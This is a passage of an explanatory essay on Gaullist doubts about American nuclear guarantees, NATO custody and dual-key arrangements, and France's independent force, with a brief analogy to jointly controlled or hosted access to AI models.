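# Gaullist doubts about American guarantees and France's independent nuclear force, with the question they raise for shared AI access

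## What did relying on American nuclear protection involve?

During the Cold War, most of Western Europe depended on American nuclear weapons for its defence. France was a member of NATO too, but under Charles de Gaulle, the general who led the country from 1958 to 1969, it turned down nuclear weapons that the American government would control and built its own nuclear strike force, the *force de frappe*. In 1966 it also left NATO's integrated command, the standing military structure in which allied forces serve under an American supreme commander, but it stayed in the alliance. The outlook behind these choices is usually called "Gaullist". It holds that a state should not leave the decision about its own survival to another state, however friendly.

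The main dates run as follows:

- April 1949: twelve states, France among them, signed the North Atlantic Treaty in Washington.
- October and November 1956: Britain, France and Israel attacked Egypt in the Suez crisis. The Soviet government made threats that implied nuclear strikes on Britain and France, the American government refused to back its allies, and they withdrew.
- October 1957: the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, and so showed that it was close to having missiles that could reach North America.
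- June 1958: de Gaulle returned to power as prime minister. He became president the following January.
- February 1960: France exploded its first nuclear device, in the Algerian Sahara.
- December 1962: President Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, met at Nassau in the Bahamas and agreed on plans for a multilateral NATO nuclear force, which de Gaulle declined to join.
- March 1966: de Gaulle announced that France would leave the integrated command.
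- April 1969: de Gaulle resigned after losing a referendum on domestic reforms. France had tested a thermonuclear bomb the year before.

French confidence in the alliance had weakened before de Gaulle returned to power. Vaïsse (2009), in *France and NATO*, attributes this mainly to the Suez crisis, American pressure on France over a planned European army, and American support for decolonisation.

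### The treaty and the command

In Article 5 of the North Atlantic Treaty, the parties agree to treat an armed attack on one of them in Europe or North America as an attack on all, and each undertakes to help by "such action as it deems necessary, including the use of armed force". Each government therefore judges for itself what help to send. The treaty does not mention nuclear weapons or set up a joint command. Its only provisions for an organisation are in Article 9, which creates a council and instructs it to set up a defence committee. Article 13 allows any party to leave on one year's notice once the treaty has been in force for twenty years, which France has never done.

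In the early 1950s, as Vaïsse recounts, the alliance developed into an organisation with a supreme headquarters in France, directed by an American general, the Supreme Allied Commander Europe (SACEUR). The United States and Canada set up bases on French soil, and the French divisions and air units stationed in Germany came under alliance command.

When Kennedy visited Paris in May 1961, de Gaulle told him that NATO was "first an Alliance, second an organization", according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1961). He said that nobody questioned the need for the alliance, but that the organisation rested on two conditions of about 1950, when the Americans had a practical monopoly of nuclear weapons and the Europeans were weak. As a result, the defence of Europe was American, with European contributions fitted in under American leadership. De Gaulle thought that neither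 condition still held, and he would not accept a system in which France had no national defence of its own. He also connected the system with the revolt of several French generals against his government that spring. He said NATO had not caused the revolt, but suggested that officers under an international command had lost the habit of answering to their own state. The record is an American interpreter's summary, so the wording is only approximately his.

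De Gaulle withdrew France from NATO's military command but kept it in the Alliance. Even reference works blur this distinction. CVCE's *France and NATO*, a summary from a research centre on European integration, says he announced in March 1966 that France would withdraw "from the Alliance", but two sentences later it describes France as still a member.

### What the guarantee consisted of

A nuclear guarantee, or extended deterrence, is a nuclear-armed state's promise to use its weapons, if necessary, to defend an ally. The North Atlantic Treaty did not explicitly make this promise, so the American guarantee consisted of what American governments said and did alongside it. The United States committed short-range nuclear weapons to NATO in July 1953, and the first warheads reached Europe in September 1954, according to *Nuclear weapons sharing, 2023* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2023).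 By 1971 there were more than 7,000 in Europe.

The United States also kept troops in Europe. Kennedy told de Gaulle that their presence would make Soviet leaders understand that an attack on the allies was "physically and automatically an attack on the United States". He granted that a guarantee works only if both allies and enemies trust it. De Gaulle was not sure that either did, now that the Soviet Union could destroy American cities in return.

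Allies had some claim to be consulted before any nuclear use, but it was weak. British prime ministers obtained written understandings on how the decision would be made, according to documents collected by the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington. The British and American governments kept these understandings secret because they feared that other European allies would ask for the same, and the Americans wanted the wording loose to keep their freedom of action.

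### Why the warheads stayed in American hands

Custody means physical possession and guarding of the warheads, and the law left American governments little room to bargain over it. Congress restricted the transfer of atomic weapons in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, often called the McMahon Act after its sponsor. It rewrote the ban in 1954 and widened it in 1958 to cover foreign commerce. The present wording, which dates partly from 2004 and is reproduced in govinfo's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare*, makes it unlawful to transfer, acquire, possess or export "any atomic weapon", with a short list of exceptions.

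The exceptions grew in July 1958. Under the US Congress' *Public Law 85-479* (1958), the president could let an ally have military reactors and their fuel, as well as non-nuclear parts of weapons systems, provided those parts would not help it much in designing a bomb. Non-nuclear parts of the weapons themselves, and nuclear material for use in them, could go only to a nation that had already "made substantial progress in the development of atomic weapons". Britain, unlike France, had its own bomb by then. The law did not authorize the transfer of complete weapons to any country. The United States and Britain signed a broad agreement the day after it was enacted. According to ICAAD's *Mutual Defense and NATO*, an account in an online archive of nuclear documents, Canada, France, West Germany, Greece, the Netherlands and Turkey had narrower agreements within a year.

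The statute required American custody of the weapons, but officials also wanted it for diplomatic reasons. In an internal memorandum of 28 February 1961, State Department staff described preventing the spread of independent nuclear forces as a delicate element of foreign policy, and argued that civilians should be able to assure other nations that the stockpiles were under control. The department had already assured the Soviet government that the United States kept "exclusive custody" of the weapons meant for NATO forces.

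In December 1957, two months after Sputnik, NATO's council adopted a scheme that let allied forces train to use nuclear weapons they were not allowed to have. The United States would store warheads in Europe under its own guard, close to allied aircraft and missiles but apart from them. Only the president could release them, though he could delegate that authority to SACEUR in wartime. Once he had done so, according to Kristensen and colleagues, the weapons would pass to NATO control. At least one American custodian stayed with the weapons at all times, while the host country provided security around them.

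Each host then signed its own stockpile agreement. According to the State Department memorandum, which quotes typical clauses, these agreements did not commit the United States to hand over the weapons at any specific time. They set out what would happen "when the weapons are released". An ally could buy the aircraft, train the pilots and guard the base, and still have no legal claim to a warhead when it wanted one.

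### How two keys worked

In a dual-key arrangement the ally owns the missile or aircraft, the United States holds the warhead, and both must consent to its use. One example was Thor, an American missile with a range of 1,500 miles and a 1.44-megaton warhead. Sixty were stationed in eastern England and the Midlands under an agreement of 22 February 1958. The British government "owned and manned" the system, a minister told Parliament (Hansard, 1983). In *The Other Other Missiles of October*, Twigge and Scott (2000) reconstruct the dual-key procedure from archives and the recollections of Royal Air Force (RAF) officers.

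Under the first plan, the warheads for the Thor missiles would have stayed in central stores until a crisis. Making a missile ready would have taken 57 hours if the warheads were at the Lakenheath air base, or 24 hours if they were at the main missile bases. With a warhead already fitted, it took 15 minutes. British intelligence expected no more than 24 hours' warning of a heavy Soviet attack, so a Thor without its warhead was close to useless. The decision to fit the warheads came in May 1960.

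American custody could no longer mean keeping warhead and missile apart, because the warheads now sat on British missiles. An American detachment remained on the sites. According to the Federation of American Scientists, it kept and maintained the warheads, received and acted on American release orders, ran American communications and trained the RAF. But Christian Herter, the American secretary of state, received a warning that "the only real control is possession of one of the firing keys", and that an ally with the other key could claim exclusive custody just as well.

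A launch required a joint decision by the British and American governments, made in light of the circumstances and their undertaking in Article 5. Each government then sent its own order. The American order went from Strategic Air Command through an air division headquarters to the squadrons, and the British order went from the Air Ministry through Bomber Command. The crew checked the equipment and target data, drew back the shelter, raised the missile, fuelled it and switched it to internal power. They could pause eight minutes from launch, with the missile upright and empty, or two minutes from launch, with it fuelled. In the last phase, an RAF officer and a US Air Force officer authenticated the launch codes and then turned separate keys, the British one to start the launch sequence and the American one to arm the warhead.

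The two vetoes were equal on paper, but the American one may have been weaker in practice. Twigge and Scott think it virtually inconceivable that anyone could have overridden the British veto, since only one American took part in a launch, but "perhaps not impossible" that a British crew could have armed a missile without permission. In 1960 an RAF officer accidentally armed one by leaning on the American keyway. Another remembered finding ways round the system as "a game we all played". Twigge and Scott found no sign that any crew seriously intended to bypass it.

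The trouble extended beyond Thor. Members of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1961), which oversaw nuclear matters in Congress, visited more than fifteen installations in eight countries and wrote to Kennedy about a "fictional" custody system. They singled out the Jupiter missiles in Italy and Turkey, which came under SACEUR. Kristensen and colleagues add that some allies could have launched weapons on their own, especially those on aircraft ready for immediate take-off. Kennedy temporarily halted further deployments, and in 1962 the Americans began fitting coded locks to their weapons. The locks may have provided little protection at first. Bruce Blair, a nuclear security expert, claimed that the code was all zeros until 1977 and that this was an open secret. NATO today describes American control and custody of the weapons in Europe as "absolute".

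### Four powers

"Control" of a nuclear weapon can mean owning the missile or aircraft that delivers it, holding the warhead, ordering its use, or blocking its use. Cold War arrangements divided these among allies in different ways.

| Arrangement | Owns the delivery vehicle | Holds the warhead | Orders use | Can block use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NATO stockpile for allied forces, from December 1957 | The ally | The United States, until release | The American president, or SACEUR if the president delegates | The United States, by keeping the warhead; the ally, by keeping its forces back |
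| Thor in Britain, 1959–1963 | Britain | The United States | Both governments together | Either government |
| A fully national force | The state itself | The state itself | The state itself | The state itself |

A second key let an ally block the launch of an American nuclear weapon but not order one. That veto was valuable to a government that feared the Americans would drag it into a nuclear war. The British government, under attack from the Labour opposition over American nuclear operations in Britain, was keen to show voters that it had one. But de Gaulle's main doubt was whether the Americans would use nuclear weapons for Europe at all, and a French key to an American warhead would not have eased that doubt. To order a nuclear strike without American consent, France needed its own warheads on its own aircraft or missiles.

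### The same question for AI

Access to advanced artificial intelligence (AI) can be divided in a similar way. Model weights are the trained numbers that make up an AI model; anyone who holds them and has enough computing power can run it. Under hosted access, a customer uses a model that runs on the supplier's computers, where the supplier can switch it off. An open-weight model's developer has published the weights, so others can run copies that the developer cannot recall. Under jointly controlled AI access, several parties must consent to the use, release or withdrawal of a model or its computing power. A state with hosted access is in something like the position of an ally whose aircraft wait beside an American warhead store. Both can prepare, but someone else decides whether the ally gets the warheads or the state gets the model. In June 2026 an American order barred foreign nationals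 from two AI models. This gave other governments a practical reason to ask about AI what France had asked about warheads, namely when a state refuses shared control and builds its own.

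## Would Washington have risked New York for Paris?

De Gaulle's refusal to depend on the United States began with a guess about what an American president would do if Soviet armies were winning a war in Europe. He described NATO's conventional forces to Kennedy as a shield meant to gain time until American nuclear weapons were used. The American guarantee was therefore a promise to use nuclear weapons first if those forces failed. A president could keep that promise at little risk to his own country until the Soviet Union became able to strike American territory, as it was by the early 1960s.

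### How the doubt arose

Pierre Gallois, a retired French air force general, had campaigned for a national nuclear force for a decade. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *De Gaulle's Force de Dissuasion* (1964), an American article sympathetic to the French case, he divided the years since 1945 into three periods. Until 1953 the United States had first a nuclear monopoly and then an overwhelming lead. In 1953 and 1954 the Soviet Union acquired a hydrogen bomb but could not yet reach American territory, so the American threat to retaliate for an attack on Europe was still believable. In 1957 the Soviet Union developed a missile that could carry such a bomb to North America. From then on, Gallois thought, the two great powers were fairly safe from each other, but neither could believably promise to protect anyone else.

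The argument runs in five steps:

1. Soviet conventional forces attack Western Europe and break through, and only nuclear weapons can stop them.
2. If the United States strikes the Soviet Union, Soviet missiles destroy American cities.
3. To save an ally's cities, the president must therefore put his own at risk.
4. A president who sees this may hold back when the moment comes, whatever he or his predecessors promised.
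5. Soviet leaders can see it too, so the promise deters them less even in peacetime.

American officials did not dispute that their cities had become vulnerable, but they denied that a president would hold back because of it, or that Soviet leaders would bet on him doing so.

Maurice Couve de Murville, the French foreign minister, made the argument to the American ambassador, James Gavin, in April 1961. Gavin reported the conversation in *Telegram From the Embassy in France to the Department of State*. Couve de Murville distinguished tactical weapons, which would be used in the territory between the two great powers, from strategic weapons, which would hit the United States or the Soviet Union themselves. If Soviet forces drove through Germany into France, he expected the Americans to use tactical weapons. He thought it "entirely unrealistic" to expect them to use strategic ones unless the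 Soviet Union had already used its own against the United States. He thought such a war would completely destroy Western Europe and might end in a "nuclear liberation" after little of it was left. Gavin was unsure how far these views reflected de Gaulle's, and Couve de Murville admitted that he had little background in nuclear matters.

He had described a different fear from simple abandonment, that the Americans would use nuclear weapons but only on European soil. In *Europe, France and nuclear deterrence*, the French diplomat Céline Jurgensen writes that people across Europe had the same fear at the end of the 1950s. They worried that Washington would accept a nuclear war limited to Europe and keep its home-based arsenal out of it, to spare Americans from reprisals. A guarantee can fail in either way, because a president who wants to protect American cities can fire nothing or fire only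 at targets far from home.

The Suez crisis, though often told as part of this story, raised a different doubt. According to *Articles et documents sur la dissuasion nucléaire* (2025), from the French defence ministry's research institute, IRSEM, Suez exposed the limits of French autonomy within the alliance, while Sputnik exposed the limits of the American commitment to Europe. The American refusal to support a French war of choice at Suez was poor evidence of what the United States would do if the Soviet Union invaded France.

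### The conversation of 31 May 1961

De Gaulle made the argument to Kennedy at the Elysée Palace. According to the State Department record, he said that the United States, now in danger itself, would find it "extremely difficult" to decide to use nuclear weapons. He was especially unsure that it would use them first against a purely conventional attack. He also said that because the United States now had commitments in Africa, Asia and Latin America, defending the West no longer simply meant defending Europe.

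De Gaulle doubted that tactical nuclear weapons offered a way out. If both sides used them and then stopped, he argued, Soviet and American weapons would devastate Western and Central Europe while leaving Russia and the United States "unscathed". He also doubted that either side would stop. He said American nuclear power remained a major part of the free world's defence and wanted it strengthened, but he saw it as a last resort. In a conventional war, he thought Germany should be the vanguard, France the second line and the United States a reserve, "committed fully but not at the first moment".

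Kennedy answered that the defence of Europe and the defence of the United States were "one and the same thing". He said the United States kept troops in Europe because it would face certain defeat if an enemy took over Europe's resources and manpower. He granted that it had been slow to enter the two world wars, but it had gone into Korea without hesitating, and he thought this should give the allies confidence. The State Department has withheld several passages of his reply, including lines directly before and after the remark about the troops.

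De Gaulle replied, "Since you say so, Mr. President, I believe you", but then asked whether one could be certain. He thought the United States would use nuclear weapons, but only where it felt its own territory directly threatened, and he said the same of the Soviet Union and of France once it had a bomb. He had also heard that the Americans meant to raise the threshold for nuclear use, and he took this to mean that in some cases they had decided against it. He said that nobody in Europe knew which cases, and that in Kennedy's place he would not know either.

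Kennedy said that raising the nuclear threshold was a matter of control. Some American companies and battalions had nuclear weapons and might use them in a local clash, for example over Berlin. Stronger conventional forces would give a president time without changing the commitment to Europe.

He also asked how France, once it had nuclear weapons, would convince the Germans that it would use them in the common cause. Germans could doubt Paris for the same reasons the French doubted Washington. Italy, Turkey and Greece would never have nuclear forces and would always need someone's guarantee. If every ally decided that it could rely only on its own weapons, those without any would drift towards neutralism and the alliance would fall apart.

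De Gaulle argued that because the Rhine is much narrower than the Atlantic, France might feel more closely tied to Germany's defence than the United States did to France's. Georges Pompidou, his prime minister, added in July 1962 that a continental country "exposed to the first danger" would leave an opponent in no doubt about the consequences of even a limited attack. But this is a difference of degree, because by de Gaulle's own rule a state uses nuclear weapons only when its own territory is directly threatened, and a Soviet army in Hamburg would still be outside France. In *Memorandum from Ball to President Kennedy, July 22* (1963), George Ball, the American under secretary of state, thought the Germans would take little comfort from a promise that de Gaulle would put his force at the service of the West, given his record with NATO. Later French presidents have cautiously gone further,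 saying that France's vital interests do not stop at its borders.

### Where the phrase comes from

In popular accounts, de Gaulle asked Kennedy on this visit whether he would trade New York for Paris. Those words are not in the released text of either the 31 May session on NATO or the later session in which the two men summed up their talks, but both texts have gaps. The second is missing about half a page just after de Gaulle begins to restate Kennedy's position on when the United States would use nuclear weapons. The State Department also printed records of other Paris talks in a separate volume on the Berlin crisis, according to the notes to *Memorandum From the Director of the United States Information Agency (Murrow)*, so the exchange may have taken place in one of those talks.

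Couve de Murville made much the same point in April, before the visit, but he spoke of Germany or France "being overrun" and named no cities. These records support crediting de Gaulle with the thought, but they do not establish who first put it as New York for Paris, or when.

### A promise to consult

At the closing session de Gaulle said he had insisted on an answer because Europe needed to know when, how and in what circumstances the Americans would use nuclear weapons. According to the State Department record, Kennedy then extended to France the assurance that Eisenhower had given Britain, and de Gaulle welcomed it. The United States would consult France before using nuclear weapons anywhere in the world, unless an attack was so imminent that American survival was at stake.

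Like a second key, however, the assurance did little for his main worry, since no amount of consultation obliges a president to act.

Kennedy also could not be sure that his promises impressed the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, whom he met in Vienna immediately afterwards. On 6 June he briefed leaders of Congress, according to notes published with the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the Vienna talks. He told them that Khrushchev thought the nuclear balance now kept the United States from using nuclear weapons "for local purposes", and that the Soviets felt the American edge had gone. Khrushchev had wanted to know "whether we would fight", and Kennedy had gone back to him after lunch to make the American position on Berlin plain. Within a week of reassuring de Gaulle, Kennedy was reporting that the guarantee looked to Moscow much as de Gaulle thought it did. This is weak evidence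 of what Khrushchev would have risked, because Kennedy was describing his impression of an adversary who had every reason to sound confident.

### Gallois and the small force

Even if the American promise was doubtful, France still had to show that its own weapons would do better. It could never match the Soviet arsenal, but Gallois argued that it did not have to. He relied on proportional deterrence, the claim that a small force deters a great power if the damage it can do exceeds the value of the country it protects. Air & Space Forces Magazine illustrated the claim with rough figures. The Soviet Union might accept the loss of twenty million people and a third of its industry to destroy the United States. It would hardly accept such losses to destroy France, so a smaller force could protect France.

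This claim determined France's choice of targets. A force too small to destroy Soviet missile sites could still destroy Moscow and Leningrad, and French governments said openly that they would target cities. The first French bomb had a yield of around sixty kilotons, far less than the largest Soviet weapons but enough to destroy a city.

Gallois's best-known example was Hungary, where Soviet troops crushed a revolt in November 1956. He wrote that Moscow would probably have negotiated if the Hungarian government had been able to inflict "only three 'Hiroshimas'" on the Soviet Union. The magazine found this plausible because the United States had gone to the brink of war over a small Soviet missile force in Cuba in 1962. Those missiles made Washington cautious about attacking the island, but they also provoked the crisis, which ended with their removal. Three Hungarian bombs might likewise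 have provoked an attack before the government could use them.

The magazine also defined credibility as the value of the military means multiplied by the will to resist, so credibility is zero if either is zero. Gallois thought a nation could not lend its will to another. A nation facing its own destruction might fire, but no aggressor would believe its threat to fire on behalf of a country it protected. De Gaulle took the same position in April 1964, saying that without its own force France would entrust its existence to a foreign and "uncertain protectorate".

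Even sympathetic accounts did not rely on France alone to deter an attack. The magazine added that an attacker willing to absorb a French reprisal would still have to fear that the Americans might intervene. If so, the American guarantee still had some value even when a response was only possible, and a second French general built his case on that.

### Beaufre and several centres of decision

André Beaufre had been a senior officer at NATO's headquarters and represented France in its standing group in Washington until 1961. He explained his ideas to a wide public in *Le Monde*, in articles such as *Introduction à la stratégie atomique. II. La dissuasion* (Beaufre, 1963), and more fully in his book *Dissuasion et stratégie* the following year. Unlike Gallois, he thought that alliances still mattered in the nuclear age. He chaired a meeting of European strategists in Paris in November 1963,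 and the Institute for Strategic Studies' *Minutes of the First Meeting* (1963) record him saying that de Gaulle did not conceive of France's defence "other than through the Atlantic alliance". He saw no inconsistency in France having its own policies within the alliance.

His case for several centres of decision rests on the attacker's uncertainty. If the alliance had only one nuclear power, Soviet leaders could act once they decided that Washington would hold back. With a second, independent power, they would also have to judge Paris, which had different interests and might fire at a different point, and consider whether a French strike would draw in the Americans. On this view, a modest French force is worth more inside the alliance than on its own, because much of its effect comes from the risk of American involvement.

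The idea outlasted both men, and in 1974 NATO's members formally recognised in their Ottawa declaration that the French force contributed to the alliance's overall deterrence. The doubt has lasted too. The nuclear strategist Brad Roberts, in his preface to *Second Centers of Nuclear Decision Making* (Hoell, 2026), describes allies who worry about American promises as threats to the American homeland grow, and who have recently also come to doubt Washington's political will to protect them at all.

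The weakness of Beaufre's argument is that Washington could read it as a threat. If the French force deterred partly because it might pull the United States into a nuclear war, then France could take the decision to fight one out of the American president's hands, and American officials objected to that.

### Schelling on troops and on risk

Thomas Schelling, an American economist who became one of the main theorists of deterrence, thought the French had framed the question wrongly by imagining a president facing a clear choice between losing Paris and losing New York. He agreed that a threat to choose national ruin deliberately is hard to believe, but he did not think deterrence depended on such a threat.

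One of his answers was the tripwire. In *Arms and Influence* (1966) he discussed the small Western garrison in Berlin, which could not have held the city against a Soviet attack. But its soldiers could die in numbers and in a manner that would make it very hard for their government to stop there. A president would face a different choice once thousands of Americans had been killed. Kennedy's remark that an attack on Europe would automatically be an attack on the United States rests on the same reasoning.

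The other answer, from *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), was what Schelling called "the threat that leaves something to chance". In a serious war between nuclear powers, units lose contact, commanders misread orders and each side reacts to what it thinks the other has done, so neither government fully controls how far the fighting spreads. A president can therefore threaten the Soviet Union over Paris without promising to destroy it, by starting a process, or letting his troops be caught up in one, that might end in its destruction. Even a Soviet leader who is certain that no president would choose that outcome has to consider that it might happen without anyone choosing it.

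This is a strong reply to the claim that the guarantee had become empty, but it would not have reassured de Gaulle. The chance of a war getting out of hand might be large or small, and such a war would probably destroy France before it reached New York. The reasoning also supports Beaufre as much as Kennedy, because if deterrence comes from risk that nobody controls, a separate French force adds to that risk.

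### Flexible response and the Ann Arbor speech

The Kennedy administration was meanwhile trying to reduce that risk through flexible response, a strategy of meeting an attack first with conventional forces and delaying the use of nuclear weapons. Its supporters thought it made the guarantee more believable, because a president is more likely to keep a promise that does not require him to start with nuclear war. French officials saw the delay as one more sign that the Americans hoped to fight in Europe without putting their own country at risk.

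According to Le Rubicon's *Défense européenne* (2024), the strategy also required a single centre of decision, in Washington. France could not afford the conventional forces the strategy required, or an arsenal as varied as the American one. According to the same account, these considerations helped speed up work on an independent French force.

Robert McNamara, Kennedy's secretary of defense, made the public case against independent nuclear forces in a speech at Ann Arbor, Michigan, on 16 June 1962. He proposed that in a nuclear war the United States should aim first at the enemy's military forces and spare its cities, while keeping enough weapons in reserve to destroy them later. The enemy would then have a reason to spare Western cities too. The plan required tight central control of the alliance's nuclear weapons. If France decided on its own to fire at Moscow on the first day, Soviet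 leaders would no longer have a reason to spare American cities.

McNamara also thought that a small force would fail as a deterrent. An enemy might destroy it on the ground, and a government that used it against cities would be committing suicide. He called limited nuclear forces that operated independently "dangerous, expensive, prone to obsolescence, and lacking in credibility as a deterrent". He soon explained that he had not meant Britain, whose bombers operated with the American force, so he almost certainly meant France.

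The charge of suicide applies to the United States as well as France. If it is incredible that France would fire at Soviet cities and lose its own, it is also incredible that the United States would do so for France's sake. Gaullists replied that France would fire when it was about to cease to exist as a state, while the United States would still be untouched. But an invaded country has not lost everything. Most French people survived the German occupation that began in 1940. A French president with Soviet tanks in Alsace and his cities intact would still have had a great deal to lose by firing.

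French officers resented the tone as well as the content of the American case. General Paul Stehlin, a former head of the French air force, complained that some Americans had more faith in Soviet control of an enormous arsenal than in French control of a modest one.

### Aron against both sides

Raymond Aron, a sociologist and newspaper columnist, was the best-known French critic of Gallois. In *Le Grand Débat* (1963), he judged much of the American strategy sensible. He thought that a threat that amounts to suicide does not become believable merely because a nation makes it on its own behalf. He also rejected the idea that nuclear weapons had made alliances worthless, since he thought a small force was most useful when the adversary had to reckon with a large one behind it. He saw some value in a French force as insurance in case the Americans left, but did not accept that it could take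 their place.

Aron did not side with Washington on everything. The American columnist Walter Lippmann had compared the Western alliance to a fast car on a mountain road, where only one person can hold the wheel and passengers are safer if they do not grab at it. Aron replied that it was "expecting a lot" of Europeans to have complete faith in the driver when they knew so little of his intentions. He accepted the case for a single command but thought the Americans owed their allies a better account of how they would use it.

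Another American objection was less about will than about whether the force would survive an attack. In RAND's *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, the strategist Albert Wohlstetter argued that deterrence "is not automatic". He thought people underestimated how hard it would be to maintain in the 1960s, partly because they counted each side's striking forces and partly because wishful thinking led them to underrate the Soviet ability to strike first. A bomb deters only if it can still be delivered after a surprise attack. Such an attack endangers a small air force on a few known runways far more than a large and dispersed one, and Gallois's comparison of damage with the value of the prize does not account for this danger.

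### A worked example

The U.S. Naval Institute (1964) described deterrence as the enemy's decision that the risks and possible losses of a step exceed its gains. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an attacker would gain 10 by conquering France. It holds back if the chance of retaliation multiplied by the damage retaliation would do exceeds 10.

| Who might retaliate | Chance | Damage | Chance × damage | Result |
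|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, as a doubter sees it | 5% | 100 | 5 | Attack pays |
| France | 60% | 40 | 24 | Attack does not pay |
| United States, as a believer sees it | 15% | 100 | 15 | Attack does not pay |

If there is a 5% chance that the United States would use its arsenal to defend France, the American guarantee fails to deter an attack, even though that arsenal is by far the more destructive. The French force would do less than half the damage, but it succeeds because France is much likelier to use it. This is Gallois's argument. If the American chance is 15%, however, the guarantee is enough by itself. France needs its own force only if that chance is below 10%.

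The other positions can be expressed by changing the same numbers. McNamara and Wohlstetter would dispute the 60% chance of French retaliation. If France is 90% likely to order retaliation, but its force has only a 25% chance of surviving a first strike well enough to carry it out, the real chance is 22.5%. That gives 9, which is too little to deter. Beaufre would add the French and American contributions. If the chance of French retaliation is only 15%, France contributes 6 and a doubtful United States contributes 5. Neither is enough to deter alone, but the total of 11 is. As for Kennedy's question about the Germans, if France is 10% likely to retaliate for an attack on West Germany, its force contributes only 4 to West Germany's defence.

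Real leaders do not calculate this way, and a Soviet government might have recoiled from even a small chance of losing Moscow. Every force in the table, including the doubtful American one, would be more effective against a more cautious attacker. The example still shows that a small difference of opinion was enough to support opposite policies. De Gaulle and Kennedy could have agreed on almost everything except whether a president would act one time in twenty or three times in twenty.

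Nobody could find out which was right. Deterrence depended on how likely Soviet leaders thought American retaliation was, and they had good reason to hide their estimate. The president could not give the true figure either, because he had never faced the decision and his successors might decide differently. De Gaulle acknowledged this uncertainty on 31 May when he remarked that in Kennedy's place he would not know the answer himself. Better research has not removed the difficulty. *Multilateral Deterrence* (Payne, 2022) observes that some of the factors that make deterrence work are obscure, and that nobody can tell how much the unknown ones matter.

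The Soviet Union did not invade Western Europe before or after France gained an operational force in 1964, but that does not settle whether Washington would have risked New York for Paris. The peace is consistent with a 15% chance of American retaliation, but also with a 5% chance and an attacker with little to gain. At Beaufre's meeting in 1963, the Italian federalist Altiero Spinelli disputed the assumption that Soviet policy was aggressive in the way Hitler's had been. He thought Moscow was waiting for power to come to it, while Western planners prepared for a massive attack. If Soviet leaders valued the prize at only 2, even the doubter's 5% chance of retaliation was more than enough to deter them.

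De Gaulle treated the uncertainty itself as a reason to build a nuclear force. He said in 1964 that for France to give up the means of deterrence while it could have them would be "to attract the lightning after having thrown away the lightning rod". An unnecessary force wastes money, whereas the lack of a necessary one could destroy the country. This reasoning is hard to fault as insurance, but it would apply to every protected ally, and most of them never built a bomb. It also assumes that building a force doesn't change the chance of American retaliation. Suppose French independence made the Americans less committed to Europe, and that chance fell from 15% to 5%. France would still have its own 24%. West Germany, which had been relying on the American 15%, would have 5% from the United States and 4% from France, one percentage point less than it needed.

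## Which American offers did France refuse, and why did Britain accept one?

American governments offered France more than the promise de Gaulle doubted. Between 1957 and 1963 they proposed to station missiles and bombs on French soil, sell France submarine missiles, bring it into a joint nuclear fleet and help it improve its own weapons. None of these proposals led to an agreement. Martins explains in *Deterrence* that British governments too wanted a second centre of nuclear decision in Europe in case Washington held back. Yet Britain bought American missiles in 1962 and has relied on them ever since.

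### Missile sites in France

The first offer came in December 1957, before de Gaulle returned to power, when the American government wanted its allies to accept intermediate-range missiles. These could reach the Soviet Union from Western Europe but not from America. On the eve of that month's NATO summit in Paris, Eisenhower spent an hour urging the French premier, Félix Gaillard, to be more receptive to the idea, "apparently with some success", The Harvard Crimson (1957) reported. The summit approved the missiles and stockpiles of warheads but left the sites to later negotiation, so reluctant members such as Norway and Denmark could still refuse, according to The Harvard Crimson.

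De Gaulle rejected American launching pads, and in 1959 the American magazine Time listed this first among his quarrels with NATO. France and the United States never negotiated detailed terms, but these would probably have resembled the dual-key terms for Thor missiles in Britain.

### De Gaulle's counter-proposal of 1958

De Gaulle wanted a share of the decisions more than he wanted American hardware. He raised this with John Foster Dulles, Eisenhower's secretary of state, in Paris in July 1958. According to Goodman's *de Gaulle's NATO policy in perspective*, de Gaulle wanted the allies to recognise France as a world power. Dulles warned that NATO would suffer if France set itself above West Germany and Italy. De Gaulle answered that neither country seemed upset by Britain's special position.

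On 17 September 1958, de Gaulle wrote to Eisenhower and Macmillan that the allies shared the risks of Western policy without sharing the decisions (*Lettre et mémorandum du général de Gaulle au général Eisenhower*). He had in mind the landings in the Middle East and a crisis in the Formosa Strait, between China and Taiwan, either of which might have grown into a war that involved France. He proposed a new organisation at world level, with France as a direct member, to take joint decisions on political questions that affected world security. It would also draw up strategic plans, notably on the use of nuclear weapons, and carry them out if necessary. Commands for the Arctic, the Atlantic, the Pacific and the Indian Ocean could come under it. Until the allies agreed, France would not develop its part in NATO any further, and it might invoke the treaty's revision clause. Later accounts usually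 call this a proposal for a three-power "directorate", but de Gaulle did not use the word.

Eisenhower declined on 20 October. He agreed that the threat was worldwide, but he would not let other allies think that three governments were settling their vital interests without them. Paul-Henri Spaak, NATO's secretary general, had already drafted a reply to de Gaulle that an American diplomat called "vigorously opposed to the triumvirate". In *Letter From Secretary of State Dulles to Secretary General*, Dulles told Spaak that he doubted whether de Gaulle's suggestion was the answer and that he did not want to turn NATO into a means of "reincarnating Western dominance of the world". Senior German diplomats complained to Goodman about two classes of membership, since West Germany supplied more troops to NATO than any other European member.

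De Gaulle was badly placed to answer this objection because he refused to let the United States make decisions about nuclear war for France. Three governments would have made those decisions for West Germany and Italy.

Martins writes that the British government opposed machinery for consulting allies about nuclear use, partly because it feared that consultation would weaken the deterrent if the Soviet Union attacked quickly. Macmillan preferred "some secret tripartite machinery in London", according to a note to Eisenhower's *Letter From President Eisenhower to Prime Minister Macmillan*, and saw such talks as a way of dealing with the memorandum.

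The Americans and the British offered France talks instead of an organisation. Diplomats from the three countries met twice in Washington in December 1958, twice on the Far East the following February and for four days on Africa in April. The Americans and the British then offered further talks on Africa between military experts. In August 1960 Eisenhower complained that the French chair had been empty for a year and a half. He later recalled offering to send senior political and military staff to London to plan with the British and the French for any part of the world, but said of de Gaulle that "it was all or nothing with him."

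Goodman concludes that de Gaulle cared more about rank than about policy. He draws heavily on a biography by the journalist David Schoenbrun and on Eisenhower's memory of a quarrel he took part in. The empty chair supports his conclusion, but the dispute was also about policy. In June 1960 de Gaulle asked for an equal voice in joint decisions on the use of nuclear weapons, and that October he said publicly that the free world should drop no atomic bomb anywhere unless France had accepted it. This would have given France a veto over the American and British arsenals, which joint planning in London would not have done, however senior the planners.

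### Bombs in France and the departure of 200 aircraft

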